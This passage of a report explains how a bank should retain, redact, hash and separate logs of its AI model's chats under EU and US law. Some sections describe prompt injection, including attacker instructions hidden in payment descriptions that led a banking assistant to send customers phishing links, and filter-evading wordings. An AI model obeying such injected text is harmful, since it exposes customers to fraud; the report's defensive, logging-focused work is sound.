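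The third row is the one a bank could most easily fall under by accident. It might add a loan-advice tool to its assistant without considering that the assistant would then be assessing borrowers. The act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never a system that profiles people, and estimating a customer's ability to repay from her transactions is profiling.

Article 12 of the act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company using such a system to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for providers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period under both articles. Banks must keep these logs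 with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A scoring system already in lawful use by its deadline is exempt from them until its design changes significantly.

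Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the transparency duties, which were not postponed in the same way, have generally applied since 2 August 2026. Customers must therefore be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but the duty sets no retention period for the chat.

*AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That is reasonable for a credit-scoring system from December 2027 onward, but a bank can't cite it as a reason to keep questions about groceries.

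### What European privacy law allows

Two principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, directly affect logs. Under data minimization, a bank may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. DORA doesn't override either principle. The European Commission wrote in the logging standard that the GDPR applies in full and that banks should limit personal data to what they need to detect incidents.

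These limits also apply to metadata. A record of a customer's identifier, device and tool call is personal data even if the log contains none of her words. Replacing a message with a keyed hash doesn't change that if the record still identifies her.

The GDPR also requires a bank to have a legal basis for keeping the data. If EU or member state law requires a record, that legal obligation is the basis. PCI DSS contracts and New York's regulation don't create such an obligation, because neither is EU or member state law. A European bank that keeps logs for 12 months because of its card contracts must usually rely on its legitimate interests and weigh them against its customers' interests.

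Recital 49 of the GDPR recognizes network and information security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Its examples include preventing unauthorized access and stopping malicious code. The text dates from 2016 and doesn't mention prompt injection, but instructions that make an assistant disclose account data are close to both examples. The recital supports keeping a log that can reveal such attacks, but gives much weaker support for keeping every conversation for five years in case one proves useful.

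Free text can also contain data that gets extra protection under Article 9 of the GDPR, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. A customer who explains that chemotherapy made her miss a payment has put health data into the log without being asked. The bank may be able to keep her message for a legal claim, but it can't rely on its general security argument alone, because legitimate interest isn't among Article 9's exceptions. This restriction is the best legal reason for keeping unflagged text only briefly.

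In a 2021 recommendation on logging, the French data protection authority, CNIL, advised keeping logs for between six months and one year in most cases. A company can keep them longer if a law requires it or if the company can show a particular need. The recommendation concerns records of who viewed, changed or deleted personal data in a system, so it is a good guide for a bank's metadata, but it is not permission to keep conversations for a year.

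A bank that keeps text for security can't automatically use it for other purposes. A team that wants to test a new detector on old conversations must follow Article 16 of the logging standard, which normally allows only anonymized, pseudonymized or randomized production data in test systems. Test systems may use real data only for specific tests, for a limited time and with approval.

### Requests to see or delete the log

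A customer can ask for a copy of her personal data, and the bank normally has one month to reply. The data includes any conversations the bank still has, and can include the log of who looked at her account. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank, Pankki S, was entitled to know when and why staff had consulted his data, but not usually which employees had done so.

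The same reasoning should apply when an assistant reads an account. For the grocery question, the bank could tell the customer that the assistant read 23 card payments at 14:02:11 to answer a question about spending. If her brother asked the question, she may find out from this answer. Payment descriptions can complicate the copy because they contain the names and messages of people who never spoke to the assistant.

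Customers can also ask the bank to delete their data, but the bank can refuse while a law requires it to keep the record or while it needs the record for a legal claim. If the bank relies on legitimate interests to keep the record and the customer objects, it needs compelling grounds to continue. A confirmed attack on the customer's account would normally be enough, but a general wish for more data to train detectors would not.

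A thief who controls an account can also send a deletion request to hide the fraud. If the bank deletes the conversation in which the thief changed the phone number, the real customer will have less evidence when she complains. The GDPR lets a company ask for more proof of identity when it has reasonable doubts. A deletion request from a new device a few days after a password reset warrants this check.

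### Card security codes that nobody asked for

A customer whose card payment has failed may paste everything printed on the card into the chat, including the three-digit security code. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025) prohibits keeping that code or a PIN after the card issuer has authorized a payment, even in encrypted form.

Banks that issue cards have a narrow exception for data they need to issue them. That exception doesn't help with a chat log, because the bank can check a code without keeping a copy of the customer's message. Usually the chat also involves no payment to authorize, so the bank has no need to hold the code until authorization.

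The bank should not keep these codes at all. It has to remove them before it writes the message to any log, including the engineers' debugging trace. A nightly cleaning program would run too late, since the code could already be in a backup or a supplier's records. The event record can still show that the customer typed a security code, which is useful if someone later misuses the card.

### Claims that a chat supplier is a wiretapper

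In the US, companies that record chats through an outside supplier have been sued under wiretapping laws. Many of the lawsuits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Damages for 10,000 Californian customers with one claim each would total $50 million.

Under the section most of these lawsuits use, a company doesn't wiretap a conversation it is part of. The plaintiffs therefore argue that the supplier is a third party listening in, and that the company helped it. Federal judges in California have disagreed about whether such a supplier counts as a third party. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the court treated a supplier that recorded only for its client as a tool, like a tape recorder. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), the judge instead asked whether the supplier could use the recordings for its own purposes.

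That difference matters for AI suppliers because they can use conversations to train models. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a judge refused to dismiss a wiretapping case about Google's AI software for call centers because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its own models. The judge did not find that Google had wiretapped anyone.

Later in 2025, a federal appeals court ruled for Converse in a case about website chats that ran on Salesforce's software, because the plaintiff had too little evidence that Salesforce read messages while they were in transit. One judge argued that the relevant clause doesn't apply to the internet. The ruling isn't a binding precedent, so the question was still open at the end of 2025.

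A bank can reduce the risk by prohibiting its supplier from using the chats for anything else, and preferably by making such use technically impossible. It should also tell customers about the recording before they type, and log which notice each customer saw and when. Courts have generally applied a one-year time limit to these claims, so the bank should keep the notice record for longer than a year, even if it deletes the chat text much sooner.

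### What the OpenAI orders did to a deletion schedule

OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to keep and separately store all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence of copied articles.

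District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve data from 26 September, although OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. The order had suspended the deletion policy for more than four months at a service with hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the case.

The order also covered businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API, unless OpenAI had agreed to keep none of their data. A bank with an ordinary contract could have promised to delete customers' conversations after 30 days, then found that OpenAI was still keeping them because of someone else's lawsuit.

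A separate dispute concerned what OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% were unrelated to the case. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Both judges considered that the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access sufficiently protected users' privacy.

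The sampled conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI still had them because users hadn't deleted them. Conversations that OpenAI had already erased by May 2025 could not be in the sample, and the preservation order covered only future deletions. Routine deletion therefore protects customers, but only if it happens before a dispute. A company must stop deleting relevant records as soon as it can reasonably expect a US lawsuit, and a court can punish it if it doesn't.

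An EU bank has to obey the courts of its own country in the same way. An order from an American court is more complicated because a foreign judgment alone doesn't make a transfer of personal data lawful under Article 48 of the GDPR. Regulators can also order preservation. Under the amended AI Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office can make companies it supervises retain data it needs for an investigation. This could affect a bank's AI supplier even where national authorities supervise the bank.

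A bank can't prevent such orders, but it can make a narrow one practical by keeping a log it can search by payment. In the earlier example of payments to 5,000 customers, the bank could find the 600 exchanges in which an assistant had read the malicious text, offer to preserve those, and continue to delete the rest. If it can't search its log this way, a judge has more reason to order it to keep everything.

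### A sample schedule for a bank in the EU

The schedule below is for an invented bank whose assistant receives a million messages a day. The bank stores message text separately from metadata and deletes both automatically unless staff have marked a record for an investigation. The periods marked as judgment are starting points that the bank's data protection officer would need to agree to.

| Record | Period | Legal minimum or judgment? |
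|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 14 months, with the latest three immediately searchable | Judgment, above the 12 months in the card contracts |
| Unflagged text | 60 days | Judgment; no legal minimum |
| Flagged text | 180 days from the alert, or 60 days from the message if an analyst dismisses the alert sooner | Judgment; no legal minimum |
| Open investigation | Until it closes, with a review every 90 days | Judgment, within DORA's limit of no longer than necessary |
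| Chat about an investment order | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks | Legal minimum |
| Logs of a credit-scoring system | At least six months, from December 2027 | Legal minimum, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Card security codes | Never stored | Ban in the card contracts |

The 14-month retention period for metadata is based mainly on the time limit for payment disputes. Under the EU's payment services directive, a customer generally has up to 13 months after a payment to report that she didn't authorize it. If she does, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and correctly recorded the payment. A report on the last permitted day would leave the bank one month to find the records and stop their deletion.

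Fourteen months is longer than CNIL's usual range, so the bank should write down its reason for keeping records that long. The reason is weaker for a question about groceries than for a payment. A stricter bank could delete metadata about simple questions after 12 months, although this metadata can help trace a theft, since an intruder often looks at the account before stealing money. After 14 months, the bank can still keep daily totals, such as the number of failed lookups, because they don't identify anyone.

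The main reason to keep unflagged text is to investigate attacks that the filters missed. Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram takeovers. A bank that took as long and kept text for 30 days would have lost the conversations from the first two weeks. If it kept text for 60 days, it would still have all of them and about two weeks to stop their deletion, but it would store 60 million messages instead of 30 million, nearly all of them harmless.

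One incident at another company isn't much evidence, and the bank should replace it with evidence from its own attacks as soon as it can. If the bank discovers almost every attack within three weeks, 60 days will be hard to justify and it should shorten the period. Ryt Bank keeps no prompts after a session ends, so a much shorter period is possible.

Flagged text deserves longer because attackers come back, and analysts need to compare a new attack with earlier ones. But most flagged messages are harmless. One detector in the earlier example found 90 attacks a day and raised 1,000 false alarms. If the bank kept all of these messages for 180 days, it would hold about 196,000. If analysts dismissed the false alarms within 60 days, it would hold about 76,000:

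90 × 180 + 1,000 × 60 = 16,200 + 60,000 = 76,200

When an analyst decides that the detector flagged a conversation by mistake, the bank should automatically shorten that conversation's retention period. Otherwise, a wrongly flagged customer who wrote "ignore my last message" would have her words kept three times as long as everybody else's.

An open investigation can't have a fixed end date. The logging standard requires banks to keep evidence of incidents securely, but no longer than they need it. The 90-day review exists because staff easily forget to release old cases. When a case closes, the bank should keep only the records that support its findings, for as long as national law allows someone to bring a claim. In Germany, the ordinary limit is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it. In France, it is generally five years from when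 the claimant knew or should have known.

Under this schedule, the bank would delete the text of the 3 December 2026 grocery question on 1 February 2027 and its metadata on 3 February 2028. If the customer discovered in March 2027 that her brother had used her phone, the bank could still tell her which payments the assistant had read, but not what her brother had typed.

The bank meets these dates only if it deletes every copy. If it keeps backups for 35 days, a message deleted on day 60 stays in a backup until day 95, so the bank must either include those 35 days in the period it promises or delete from the main store sooner. Each night, a separate program should find the oldest unflagged message in each store, including the supplier's if the contract allows it. If one is 70 days old and has no investigation attached, deletion has failed and staff need to find out why.

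## Keeping less text: redaction, keyed hashes and separate stores

Customers' messages can leak from the log that stores them. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on the public internet, with no password. One table had more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers found the database within minutes of starting their search. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it, but anyone who had found it earlier could have read the chats without attacking the chatbot.

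A bank that handles a million messages a day and keeps the text for only 60 days still holds 60 million messages that a thief could copy. The bank can reduce the damage by storing less text or by making the stored text harder to read, but each method also makes investigations harder.

### Why investigators want the text

Suppose analysts learn in May about a wording that gets past the filter, and want to know whether anyone used it in April. April's filter scores won't help, because the filter didn't recognize the wording, and keyed hashes find only exact copies. The analysts have to search April's messages, which they can't do if the bank has deleted them. This is the best argument for the advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to consider logging full inputs and outputs.

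OpenTelemetry's conventions leave message text out by default, and a bank has good reason to do the same. Customers explain missed payments by mentioning an illness, a divorce or a son's gambling. If their messages leak, the bank can't make those details private again, whereas it can replace a stolen card.

The dispute is over whether a bank should keep the text of the roughly 999,000 messages a day that no detector flags, nearly all of which are harmless. Few people would object to the bank keeping the text of a confirmed attack for some months.

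### Redaction and its error rates

Redaction means removing personal details from text or replacing them with placeholders such as PHONE_1. The bank has to do this in memory, before the message reaches any log, debugging trace or backup.

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested redaction on 100 invented resumes. Fixed patterns, which find details with a regular form such as phone numbers, removed 88.9% of the personal details. They missed all 100 referees' names because names have no regular form. Adding a model that recognizes names raised the rate to 100%. The fastest version took about 13 milliseconds per resume, so speed is not a reason to leave the model out.

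A bank shouldn't expect 100% on real chats, though. The resumes all had the same layout, and the referees shared only five names. Other tests used less uniform text. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) ran several tools on more than 10,000 customer-service conversations between people, with invented personal details. In *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, people checked 28 redacted emails for remaining personal details. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) compared models on legal and medical text.

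| Test | Text | Method | Personal details found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yashwant and colleagues | Resumes | Patterns | 89% |
| Yashwant and colleagues | Resumes | Patterns and a model for names | 100% |
| Albanese and colleagues | Customer-service chats | Microsoft's Presidio | 56% |
| Albanese and colleagues | Customer-service chats | Google's redaction service | 65% |
| Albanese and colleagues | Customer-service chats | Language model on the company's own computers | 99% |
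| *CyberCane* | Emails | The study's own redactor | 68% |
| *GLiNER2-PII* | Legal and medical text | Best model in the comparison | 72% and 68% |

Presidio was also used in the resume test, with extra rules for addresses and for the name of the person the resume described, and it removed all the personal details. The difference from 56% suggests that a bank can learn little from a tool's published score and needs to test the tool on its own chats. The figure for *CyberCane* is rough because it is based on only 25 personal details, eight of which were not removed.

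Card numbers are the most urgent case for a bank. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) adjusted three detectors so that each wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations. On one test set, the detectors found the card number in 57%, 69% and 98% of the texts that contained one. On another, all three found more than 97%. The best detector, Hsu and Berlin's own, does not count the three-digit security code as part of the card number. A bank must never store that code, so it would need a separate rule to catch it.

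Detectors also depend on the words around a detail. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this free redaction model found 89% of personal dates when words explaining the date came first, but only 22% when the date stood alone. For phone numbers, the rates were 92% and 32%. In a bank chat, the assistant asks for a birth date and the customer types only the date, so the redactor has to read the question along with the answer. The model also missed many details in unusual formats, finding 67% when digits were spelled out as words and 63% when the spacing was odd.

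Redactors also remove too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined 4,648 tutoring messages that a company had redacted, and 65% of them had lost text that wasn't personal. Many of the mistakes involved plain numbers, which are common in bank chats.

Even people disagree about what counts as private. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants redacted documents. They removed 89% of the details that are sensitive in any setting, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. Some participants removed nearly all of the context-dependent details and others hardly any. A bank therefore has to write down what its redactor should remove, because "personal details" is too vague an instruction for either staff or software.

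### One message before and after

Suppose a customer types:

> It's Anna Keller. My husband Tomas is having chemo at St Mary's, so we missed the loan payment. Then I got a text saying log in at bank-check.example or call 020 7946 0991. Was that you? My card is 4000 0012 3456 7899, code 123.

| Part of the message | Likely result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller | Removed, because the bank knows its customer's name | None; the event record identifies her |
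| Tomas | Missed by patterns, probably removed by a model for names | A reader may learn whose illness it is |
| Chemo, St Mary's, the missed payment | Mostly kept, though a model may remove the hospital | A reader learns about the illness and the debt |
| bank-check.example | Removed by a rule for web addresses | The analyst loses the false login page |
| 020 7946 0991 | Removed by a rule for phone numbers | The analyst loses the criminals' number |
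| 4000 0012 3456 7899 | Removed | None, if the log keeps a keyed hash |
| 123 | Easily missed, because three digits can mean many things | The bank stores a forbidden security code |

The redacted message would still reveal its most private facts, that a man has cancer and that the couple is behind on a loan. But an analyst could no longer use it to find the false login page.

Redaction can also destroy evidence of prompt injection. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that their model sometimes misclassifies harmless random-looking strings as passwords. An attacker's encoded instruction looks similar, so the redactor might delete it.

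The bank can avoid most of these losses by extracting the evidence before redaction. It should run its detectors on the original message, compute the keyed hash, count invisible characters, and extract any web domains and any phone numbers that don't belong to the customer. It should save all the results in the metadata. *One Size Fits All?* (2025), a study of phone scam detection, adds another useful measurement, the number of personal details of each kind in each utterance. For the message above, the log could record two names, one web address, one phone number and one card number.

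A language model did best on the customer-service chats, but using one on a security log needs extra care. The models that Albanese and colleagues tested replaced each detail with a realistic invented one. That works well for training data, but an analyst could waste a day looking for an invented phone number or, worse, block an invented web address that belongs to a real company, so placeholders are safer. The redacting model can also be compromised by injection, like any model that reads the log.

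### Why a plain hash of a card number fails

A log can replace a card number with a hash, so that analysts can tell whether two records concern the same card. Nobody can calculate the number directly from the hash, but a thief can hash every possible card number and look for a match. There are fewer possible numbers to try than 16 digits would allow.

The first six digits identify the bank and are public. The last digit is a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the other 15:

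16 − 6 − 1 = 9 unknown digits, or 10⁹ candidates

If the log also shows the last four digits to help staff, only the middle six are unknown. One in ten of the 10⁶ combinations fits the check digit, which leaves 10⁵ candidates. Some banks have eight-digit prefixes, which reduces the number further.

| What the thief knows | Candidates | Time at a million hashes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit prefix | 1,000,000,000 | 17 minutes |
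| Eight-digit prefix | 10,000,000 | 10 seconds |
| Six-digit prefix and last four digits | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Eight-digit prefix and last four digits | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds |

The thief has to do this work only once, because the finished list of hashes reveals every card in the log with that prefix. Birth dates are even easier to recover, since there are only about 29,000 possible dates for adult customers.

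A keyed hash prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation:

keyed hash = H(secret key, card number)

A thief who has the log but not the key can't compute the hash of any candidate value, and a key of 256 random bits has too many possible values to try. If the key leaks, though, every hash made with it is as weak as a plain hash, so the key must be stored in a separate system from the log.

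The safest arrangement is a separate service that holds the key and returns only hashes. But a thief who can send requests to that service can test guesses without the key. At 1,000 requests a second, the thief could try 10⁵ candidates in 100 seconds, or 10⁹ in about 12 days. The bank should limit the request rate for each program that uses the service, and raise an alert when one requests far more hashes than usual.

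### When to change the key

Changing the key gives the same device or account a new hash. This limits how long anyone with the log can follow one person, but it also breaks the links analysts need between events logged before and after the change.

Changing the key used to hash device identifiers can hide slow account probing. Suppose a bank raises an alert when one device asks about eight accounts within 30 days, and a prober uses the same device to ask about a new account every three days. The prober would reach ten accounts and trigger the alert. But if the key changes halfway through, the device appears in the log as two devices with five accounts each, and the bank gets no alert.

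With hashed account numbers, the change causes the opposite error. A customer who asks only about her own account all month seems to have asked about two.

The key must therefore stay the same throughout the 30 days over which the bank counts slow probing. Because the count runs continuously, any key change would interrupt it, so the bank needs an overlap. For 30 days it writes two hashes in each record, one with the old key and one with the new, and counts with the old ones. On day 31 it starts counting with the new ones. It then deletes the old hashes from those 30 days of records, because a record with both would let anyone link records from before the overlap to records from after it.

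Staff still need old keys occasionally. If a customer disputes a payment a year later, staff can find her records only by hashing her account number with the key from the month of the payment. The bank should lock old keys away and delete each one when the last records made with it expire.

These measures do little to protect a customer if the same record also contains her unhashed customer number, so the bank has to hash that number too.

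### Redacted text can still identify people

Pseudonymizing text replaces names with codes, but the rest of the text may still identify the person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using an AI agent that could search the web. They took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarized each user's posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

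Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own profiles are probably easier to find than most. In a more realistic test, they used transcripts of an AI system's interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. The agent apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though nobody could fully confirm these matches.

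A bank customer's chat may mention an employer, a town, an unusual job and a recent bereavement, which together could identify the customer. The risk grows when the bank stores a year of someone's chats under one code, because details from separate conversations add up. It's safer to give each conversation its own code and keep the list that links the codes elsewhere.

Tool calls can reveal personal traits even without the conversation. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could guess 17 attributes of 1,000 invented users from their assistants' tool calls. The models were right 26% of the time, compared with 18% when they saw no calls. Linking calls from four different tasks raised the rate to 33%.

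That is a modest gain, and the models almost never recovered identifiers. But the parameters and results of the calls revealed much more than the tools' names and order. A bank's metadata usually identify the customer already, so a leaked parameter such as a clinic's name is linked directly to a person. The bank can often store a category instead of the parameter's exact value.

### Embeddings are not a safe substitute

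An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A bank might want to delete its messages but keep their embeddings, because analysts could then search for earlier messages that resemble a new attack. This would solve the investigators' problem in May if nobody could turn the embeddings back into text.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained a program to reconstruct prompts from their embeddings. Given only the embedding from one of OpenAI's models, it reproduced 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts exactly, apart from capital letters and spaces at the ends. Training took less than three days on five graphics processors. The prompts were 60 to 80 characters long and often had a standard form, such as a question about symptoms, so the rates may be lower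 for other messages, but customers' questions to a bank are often just as short and predictable.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method for recovering text from embeddings that needs no separate training for each embedding model. In a test on Enron emails, it recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every model tested. A bank should therefore treat an embedding as a copy of the message, with the same protection and deletion date.

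### A log in two stores

A better answer to the dispute over logging full text is to store the text separately from the rest of the log. One store holds the metadata for every session, including filter scores, tool calls, who wrote any fetched text, and the domains in replies. Detectors and analysts use this store every day. The second store holds the encrypted text, which is kept for a short time, or for longer if it has been flagged. Each event record contains an identifier for the text instead of the text itself. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot also omits the text of prompts, which other tools handle.

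An analyst who wants to read a conversation would go through these steps:

1. The analyst enters a case number, a reason and the identifiers of the texts.
2. A separate service checks that the case is open and that the analyst works on it. For more than, say, 20 conversations, a second person has to approve.
3. The service logs the request where the analyst can't edit it, then decrypts only those texts.
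4. A reviewer compares a sample of the requests with the case files each month.

The bank should encrypt each conversation with a separate key. It can then delete a conversation by deleting its key, which also makes any copies in old backups unreadable. The bank must back up the keys separately and delete those backups within a few days. Otherwise, someone could restore both the key and the text from an old backup.

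Encryption makes it harder for analysts to search for a new attack pattern, because they can't read the text. The service can run the search and return only the identifiers of matching texts. If 400 of the 60 million messages match the new wording, the analyst asks to open those 400 and never sees the others.

These searches need limits too. An analyst who searches for a neighbor's name together with "chemo" learns something about the neighbor's health from the number of matches alone. The service should log every search and require approval for any that names a person.

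If the bank left its text store open to the internet, as DeepSeek did with a database, a thief would get only encrypted text. An open metadata store would still do harm, because it shows who the bank's customers are, when they log in and which payments the assistant read.

### Finding patterns without reading chats

Some questions about trends can be answered without anyone opening individual chats. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for summarizing how people use its assistant, Claude. A small model first describes each chat, leaving out personal details. A program then groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group, and another model checks the summaries for private information.

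Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 the company presented a pilot program that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, and reported that outside auditors had been unable to identify any users. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found, using their own copy of the system, that an attacker who could add chats to the data learned a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases.

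The medical chats in that test were invented, and the attacker already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack also succeeded less often as the number of chats grew. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit didn't consider outsiders who both add chats and read the published summaries. At a bank, any customer can add chats, so the bank should keep the summaries internal.

*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee through differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the result. This guarantee doesn't depend on a model correctly identifying what is private.

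A bank could use either approach to notice that hundreds of customers had suddenly asked whether a login request was genuine. Both would be much less useful for finding a new attack, because the first ten victims would be in a group too small to report. Lowering the minimum group size to ten would reveal the attack sooner but weaken the privacy protection.

### Which questions about the bunq attack need the text?

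Microsoft (2026) calls its AI records "metadata-first" and says they let investigators establish what happened. The phishing message in the bunq app is a good test of how much investigators can learn from metadata.

| Question | Can metadata answer it? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model read a stranger's words? | Yes, from the author field | No need |
| Whose assistants read the same payment? | Yes, from the payment identifiers | No need |
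| Did the reply contain an unfamiliar link? | Yes, if the record includes domains | Text store |
| Did the reply ask for login details? | Only if a detector checked at the time | Text store |
| Did the reply leave out a payment? | Only if a program counted the payments it listed | Text store |
| What exactly did the customer read? | No | Text store |
| What did the payment description tell the model to do? | No | Ledger |
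| Did she enter her password on the false page? | No | Later logins from new devices |

The most urgent task is finding the people at risk, and metadata are enough for that. In the earlier example with 450 false links, the bank could warn all 450 customers without opening any chats. Analysts would then read a few replies to learn how the message persuaded people and to write a better detector.

Because bunq's filters didn't stop the attack, the bank might have those replies only if it also kept unflagged text. If it kept all text for 60 days, the analyst could mark the affected conversations for investigation as soon as someone discovered the payment.

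Metadata would be less useful for finding a reply that contained no link but asked the customer to type her PIN into the chat. The domain field would be empty, so unless a detector had recognized the request, only a text search would find the reply.

After 60 days, even that search would fail, but the bank would still have the attacker's instructions because they were in a payment description, which stays in the ledger for years. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. The ledger has no copy of these, so the text store may be the only place where the bank can read them.
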